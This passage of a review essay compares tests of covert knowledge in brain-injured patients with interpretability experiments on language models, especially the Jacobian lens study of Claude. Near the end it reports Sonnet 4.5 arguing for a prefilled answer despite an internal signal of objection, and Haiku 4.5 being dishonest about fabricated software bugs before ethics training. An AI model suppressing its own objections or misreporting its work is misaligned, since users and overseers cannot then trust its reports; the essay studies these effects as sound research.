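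In one of Shanks's examples, Clark and Squire played a tone before a puff of air to the eye, and people with and without amnesia learned to blink at the tone. Clark and Squire classed participants as unaware if they correctly answered 12 or fewer of 17 questions about the sequence, and counted these participants' blinking as unconscious learning. Some of them may have known more than their answers to one questionnaire showed.

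The same thing may have happened with the celebrities whom Avidan and Behrmann counted as unrecognised after one questionnaire. A second questionnaire would help, since a participant should again miss the faces they cannot recognise.

### The limits of a single patient

Much of the evidence on these disorders comes from studying one person at a time, which has advantages. Researchers can test one person for as long as they need, and an average over several people may describe none of them. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same masked display can leave one healthy person at chance and another near perfect, and that each person's results are stable when repeated. Averages can also conceal effects that run in opposite directions in different people, but *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* found no sign of this in 26 null results from eight studies.

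The main problem is that researchers write up the striking cases, which also selects people by extreme scores. Suppose 40 patients can each choose the familiar face 65% of the time, and each takes a test of 20 choices. About five would score ten or less and appear to have no conscious recognition. If journals report only those five, covert recognition will seem to occur without any conscious recognition, even though all five patients have some. A long second test would reveal the mistake.

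A single case also cannot show how common an ability is, or which injury causes it. FE and PH showed different covert signs, and nobody has tested enough patients in the same way to say whether either pattern is typical. A patient as famous as GY, who supplied much of the evidence on both sides of the debate about blindsight, also becomes unusual as a participant.

### What researchers recommend

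Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017) argued in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing* that researchers free to choose among many methods will inevitably overestimate unconscious processing, and called for common standards. Stockart and colleagues tried to supply them through three meetings in which 32 researchers with different theories of consciousness discussed and voted on proposals. The group adopted ten proposals that at least two thirds of its members supported, and listed nine questions on which it could not agree.

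Researchers should ask people what they experienced and give them a forced choice about the feature that causes the effect, on every trial where possible. They should include some trials with no stimulus and give the direct test enough trials. They should also explain why misclassified people or trials have not produced the result.

The vote on how to ask about experience was less one-sided. About 78% preferred the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale, which is close to the scale that Overgaard and colleagues gave GR. Others objected that its users still need a cut-off for each step, and that "brief glimpse" can mean either "I vaguely saw it" or "something was there, but I have no idea what". Most of the group thought researchers should not count brief glimpses as unawareness. A minority thought that excluding them could hide real unconscious processing, since a person may glimpse an object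 without experiencing the feature being tested. Megan Peters and Matthias Michel, who have both defended unconscious perception against Phillips, took part in the meetings and much of the writing but withdrew as authors.

Schmidt and colleagues reject part of the compromise. They think researchers should stop selecting people or trials after collecting the data, a practice Stockart and colleagues allow with statistical safeguards. They also argue that asking participants two or three questions on every trial conflicts with the demand for precise measurement.

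In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips welcomes most of the advice but expects it to settle little. When someone guesses correctly and denies awareness, better tests will confirm both facts without showing whether the guess came from unconscious processing or from an experience the person did not report. This is true of GY but less true of PH, whose direct scores were at chance. More trials could show whether PH has any usable information about familiarity, which would help decide between the first two views.

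### Requirements for a claim of implicit knowledge

- The direct test should ask for the information that caused the effect, and should be no harder than the indirect test. Patients with extinction lost their advantage at comparing objects once Farah, Monheit and Wallace matched the identification test to the comparison.
- Both scores should be on one scale, with enough direct trials to detect a weak ability. SA had only about 32 trials with a number on the left.
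- Researchers should measure the person's cut-off for reporting awareness or use a task without one. GR seems to have said "seen" only when an image was clear.
- They should ask what the person felt as well as what the person saw. P4 had taken the sensations that accompanied the targets to be random.
- They should check unawareness again, with new trials, after selecting people or items for it. Herschel could miss one photograph of a person and recognise another.
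- Where possible, the task should be one in which awareness would change the answer. GY tended to name the stripes' real location when told to name the opposite one.
- Other patients should show the same result before anyone generalises from it. FE's lack of priming shows that PH's pattern is not universal.

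## The same tests applied to language models

Researchers can give a language model the same test thousands of times, so they are not limited to the 32 or so trials that SA had with numbers on the left. They can also read a model's internal states, change one and run the test again. Language models are therefore good for trying out the tests for covert knowledge, though they are only partly comparable to patients.

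A language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, using a series of layers. At each layer, every token in the text has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer alters. A model's report is the text it produces when someone asks it a question. Its knowledge is covert if information in its activations affects what it does but doesn't appear in that report.

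### Two tests of grammar

Some indirect tests need only a model's probabilities. A model that has learned how verbs agree with their subjects should give "The keys to the cabinet are lost" a higher probability than "The keys to the cabinet is lost". This test is indirect because the model isn't asked about grammar. The direct test is to ask the model whether each sentence is correct.

Researchers have doubted for some years that the two tests measure the same thing. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) tested whether answers to direct questions are a valid measure of a model's internal knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) cites evidence that comparing probabilities can reveal knowledge that the direct question masks. Judging a sentence is an extra task, and small models do it badly.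 Farah, Monheit and Wallace made much the same objection to the extinction experiments, in which naming an object required more information than comparing it with another.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 21 models. Agreement between the tests is weak evidence of introspection, because a model could judge a sentence correctly from what it has read about grammar and independently give it a high probability. So they tested whether a model's judgements matched its own probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's. A model with access to whatever produces its probabilities should show this advantage, but they found no good evidence of it.

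*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) objects that this conclusion rests on null results, which a test with little power can easily produce. It adds that, even if the conclusion is right, the judgements might draw on factual knowledge of grammar, like knowing a bread recipe, while the probabilities depend on a separate, implicit kind. The two tests would then measure different stores of knowledge, and nothing would be cut off from report. Schacter raised a similar possibility for amnesia.

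### Answers read from the activations

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that three language models hold but do not express. They scored right and wrong answers to the same questions in two ways. The external score used only what an outsider can observe, such as the probability the model gives to an answer. The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. For each score, they counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

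That count is a forced-choice score, so a model's tendency to decline to answer doesn't lower it. The internal score was higher than the external score in all three models, with an average relative gain of 40%. For example, if the external score picked the right answer in 60% of pairs, a gain of that size would raise the figure to 84% for the internal score. Sensitivity (d′) would rise from about 0.4 to about 1.4.

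Both scores concern the same question and use the same scale, unlike the scores in most studies of patients. The comparison is still not fully matched, because the classifier was trained on answers labeled right or wrong and the model's own probabilities were not tuned on such labels. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the classifier learned in training.

### Information that nothing uses

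A probe can succeed by reading information that has no effect on anything the model does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, therefore requires more than accuracy before an internal state counts as a belief. The state should also be coherent, so that if it marks a claim as true it marks the denial as false. It should work the same way across different subjects. And the model must use it, so that changing the state changes the output.

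Céline Budding applies Davies's standard instead in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense, but Budding argues that language models can, because one internal state may be the common cause of many related outputs. A probe alone cannot show that a state is a common cause, or that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers have to change the state and see which outputs change.

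### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Claude, a family of language models developed by Anthropic, the company they work for. They first needed a way to find the states that a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes an activation at some layer and estimates how a small change in it would alter the model's output, at that token and at later ones. The estimate is an average over 1,000 passages of text:

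average effect = mean of (change in the final activation, here or later ÷ change in this activation)

The model's last step turns a final activation into a score for every token. Applying that step to the average effect gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output.

Averaging across passages separates a general disposition from a local one. In an invented example, pushing an activation in direction A raises the score of "lemon" by 3 in a recipe and by 0 in nine other passages, while direction B raises it by 2 in all ten. The averages are 0.3 and 2. Direction B makes "lemon" available in general, so the lens assigns a direction much like B to that word.

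Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a few such directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, and it carries usable content only in the middle of the model. With the layers numbered from 0 to 100, the lens returns mostly noise before about layer 38, concepts relevant to the task from there to about layer 92, and mainly the next token after that.

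The researchers can also swap two concepts in an activation by measuring how much of each concept's direction it contains, then exchanging the two amounts and leaving the rest unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces "8", and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is not in the text. When the researchers swap "spider" with "ant", the model produces "6". On 50 such two-step questions, the swap changed the answer as intended 70% of the time.

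To test whether the J-space matters for report, they told the model to think of an item, such as a sport or a country, and then name it. Swapping the lens directions put a different item among the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials. They also built a representation of each concept without using the lens and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part, which held only 6 or 7% of the variation, succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

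The same method can test Davies's condition, much as a similar test would show whether a single state lies behind PH's covert responses. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in sentences about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model's answers all changed to fit China. The answer fitted the new country in 42 of 48 swaps between countries. Swaps between number words never worked, and across all categories 76 of 192 swaps worked. The model seems to use a single state for many purposes with countries, but either numbers do not work this way or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

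### Spanish replaced by French

The most informative experiment used passages that never named the language they were written in. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for that language and another, such as Spanish and French, and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Usual output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
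| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while its continuations of the text and its ability to spot the odd sentence hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. A state can therefore be readable, even in the format the model reports from, without affecting the task at hand.

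The swap changed activations only at the question's tokens. The passage's activations stayed the same, including any Spanish directions, and the model could have used those to continue in Spanish. The model had the same access in the report tasks, and its answers changed anyway, so the tasks do differ. But the result does not prove that the model can write fluent Spanish without using the J-space.

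No patient described so far behaves like the altered model. PH sorted names as if he had recognised Charles but could not name him, and he did not sincerely call him by another name. The nearest human case is a neglect patient's confabulation, in which the choice of house depends on the flames but the patient explains it by the rooms.

### Counting the characters in a line

In another experiment, the researchers made the swap at every token. The model read a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width and either continued it or answered a question about it. To break the next line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters a line contains.

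When the model simply continued one such passage, it broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. The researchers then altered the activations, swapping the lens direction for any count in the forties with the one for the matching count in the sixties, and the line still broke in the same place. When they asked for the length of the line, the model answered "46", numbers appeared in the lens at 20 tokens, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", even though the model did not have to output a number. The pattern held across 11 passages.

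The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap changes nothing where the direction is absent. It shows that the count that sets the line break is not in the format the lens reads. The language experiment gives stronger evidence, because the direction was present there and the continuation still did not depend on it.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these results with blindsight, because the line length affects what the model writes without passing through the states it reports from. But asking the model for the line length brings the count into the J-space, and the model reports it, whereas asking GY what is on his blind side does not make him see it. Extinction is a closer match, because the patient can report the missed item once the competing item is gone. A preconscious remark, which a reader misses while absorbed in a book, is also a closer match.

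The problem with the burning house test also arises in a related test by Gurnee and colleagues. They put one of two questions before the same passage, asking for either the next word or the tense. "Past" appeared in the lens only with the question about tense, though the next word fitted the tense in both cases. Because the question came first, the model processed the whole passage differently. To show that covert information later becomes reportable, the researchers would have to ask only after the passage and prevent the model from drawing on its stored activations again, just as an examiner would have to take the drawing away.

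### Removing most of the J-space

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, across either a narrow or a wide band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that a failure would not simply mean it had lost the word for its answer.

The researchers tried this on 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding an answer in a given text and judging whether sentences were acceptable English. It fell well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that they left intact, on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. The widest removal cut its accuracy nearly to zero on a set of two-step questions that it normally answered almost perfectly. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out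 its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate steps.

Performance also fell on general knowledge questions without options, but not on multiple-choice ones. This resembles the patients who pass a forced choice but can't name anything, and it raises the same doubt, because choosing an answer takes less information than producing one. The preserved judgements of acceptability are hard to reconcile with any simple claim that explicit judgement needs the J-space. They fit the suggestion that a model judges grammar from a separate store of facts about grammar.

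A smaller intervention more closely resembles the broken link of the first view. Attention heads copy information from one token to others, and Gurnee and colleagues picked out the 1% that copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully. They then told a model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected, while adding the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the activations of that message. The model named the concept on 54% of trials, but on only 9% after the researchers switched off the chosen heads. Switching them off changed the model's next token at only 5% of places in ordinary text, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. The model mostly stopped reporting the concept while its ordinary processing continued, as Schacter's model predicts for a severed connection.

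### An exclusion task for a model

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of them, Dehaene and fellow neuroscientist Lionel Naccache, suggested giving language models the tests of awareness that researchers use with people, including the exclusion task that Persaud and Cowey gave GY.

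In Gurnee and colleagues' version, each sentence implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name the country or, in the other condition, a country that the sentence was *not* describing. The researchers took 63 items on which the model could do both and removed the lens direction for the implied concept, either early in the J-space layers (38 to 54) or late (75 to 92).

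Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to produce the word, whether it was told to name France or avoid naming it. Removing it from the early layers barely affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to produce "France" when told to avoid it. Removing a different concept of the same kind raised these failures only slightly.

This resembles GY, who can name where the stripes are but tends to name that same place even when told to name the opposite one. Dehaene and Naccache compare the early layers with the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates hold back an automatic response. However, the model lost control over its answers but could still report what it knew. It could still name France, whereas GY denies seeing the stripes, so nothing had become covert by the definition used for patients.

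GY named the real location more often than chance, especially at higher contrast, so the information was pushing him towards the wrong answer. Researchers cannot make the same inference about the model without knowing how often it names France when simply asked for a country, the kind of baseline that Esterman and colleagues measured for their patients. Without it, the rise in errors might mean only that the model had lost track of what to avoid. A better parallel would vary the strength of the hint to see whether failures increase as it becomes plainer.

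The choice of items matters too. Gurnee and colleagues kept only those on which the model named the forbidden concept with a probability of 15% or less, and models tend to do worse when retested on items selected for good performance, simply through regression to the mean. The control with a different concept mostly addresses this problem. But a fivefold increase in failures can still leave them uncommon. If they rose from 3% to 15%, for example, the model would still have avoided the concept most of the time.

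### Is there a separate channel?

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark in research on consciousness. On their theory, being conscious of something means that it has entered a shared workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine could in principle meet the standard. They think the J-space has the global availability that the theory requires and shows early signs of self-monitoring. Their commentary is not fully independent, since they exchanged ideas with the research team while the paper was in progress, and Dehaene used a Claude model to help with the first draft. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on a publicly available model.

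In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown all-or-none entry to the workspace, which they regard as a reliable sign of conscious access in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts were too many, because people can keep only three or four items in mind. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

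Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI systems, are more cautious in the same collection. They distinguish three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms for letting information in and passing it on. The third is that the stream works like the brain's workspace, with specialised modules that all receive the same information. They think the paper strongly supports the first claim but gives only suggestive evidence for the second.

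Their main reason is that the lens selects directions with a large effect on future output, so it is bound to find influential ones. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, each by its own mechanism. The model would then have many states that affect what it writes, but no separate channel to awareness. The same reasoning weakens the contrast between 59% and 5%, because the remaining 93% of each concept is by construction the part the lens did not pick out. The attention heads that copy lens directions are better evidence of a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues point out that the scores are averages and that some heads may copy only fragments of the J-space.

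Another experiment supports at least two formats. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was in Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe for the language of the code, with its J-space part removed, stayed near its usual value, though real Python moved it a long way. The opposite happened with tense, where a sentence that really was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the lens's list of words. A single pool of information that both measures draw on would not easily explain these results, because each change moved one measure and hardly affected the other.

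However, lens directions run through the same units that carry everything else, so the two formats do not occupy separate parts of the model. In this respect, a language model is more like Farah's network than Schacter's diagram. It has no module to disconnect, and removing a direction both destroys information and breaks a connection.

### Training and the readiness to report

GY's criterion for saying "yes" may come from habit, instructions or his idea of himself, while a model's readiness to report comes from its training. Developers first train a model to predict text, producing a base model, and then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. The further training can make some reports more likely and others less likely, whatever the activations contain.

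Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which Sonnet 4.5 does not report a signal. They identified choices on which the model had a clear preference, such as between improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and then supplied the start of an answer that picked the other option. The word "BUT", in capitals, became more prominent in the lens readout, far more so than in the base model. In 88% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 still went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. When they supplied an answer with a factual error, or a preference that plainly didn't fit the person described, it defended the answer only 3% of the time. They did not show that training caused the silence about preferences, but the two situations seem to differ more in how ready the model is to object than in whether it has something to object to.

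Another of their experiments suggests that training also changes what lies behind the cut-off for reports. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to produce reflections based on ethical principles, but never trained it on how to do the tasks. In later tests without interruptions, its average score for dishonesty about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

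Changing what a model would report also changed its internal states and its conduct. In Phillips's dispute with Michel and Lau, the criterion for answering is at least distinct from the criterion for experience, and new wording can change GY's answers within a session. In a model, training can shift both criteria together, so we cannot treat a change in its reports as a change of criterion alone.

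A model's statements about its own experience are especially weak evidence. When researchers removed part of the J-space, the Claude models described their stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Their descriptions of how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they have not heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space seems to support rich descriptions of experience in general, not just the model's own.

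### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

An ordinary model has no injury, and its line counting is more like a healthy person's balance, which also goes on without report, than like anything PH or GY does. Researchers create the injury when they remove a direction. This is a much better experiment than a stroke because they know what they removed, can put it back, and can test the same model before and after, which nobody could do with PH. Dehaene and Naccache say that swapping one content for another "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

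A swap can also put a model into a state that no text would produce. If the altered activation contains French directions alongside much other evidence of Spanish, the model's answer shows how it resolves a conflict the researchers created. This problem matters less when researchers remove a concept than when they replace one, and removing an unrelated concept for comparison helps to control for it.

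Language models do not sweat. In prosopagnosia, the patient's own skin response distinguished familiar faces from strangers' without training, whereas a probe has to be trained on labelled examples. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is a closer equivalent to the skin response, because the model produces it without being trained for the test. This is one reason to keep using older tests of grammar, which rely on these probabilities, alongside newer tools such as probes.

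Like the direct tests for patients, the lens may not be exhaustive. It assigns directions only to single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". It also lists concepts without their relations, so it can show that "Spanish" is active but not that the model represents the passage as being in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for longer words, and on questions that depended on one, such as "photosynthesis", it recovered the word far more often than the original did. With only the original lens, a researcher would have had reason to class "photosynthesis" as outside the J-space, even though the model was using it like any other reportable concept.
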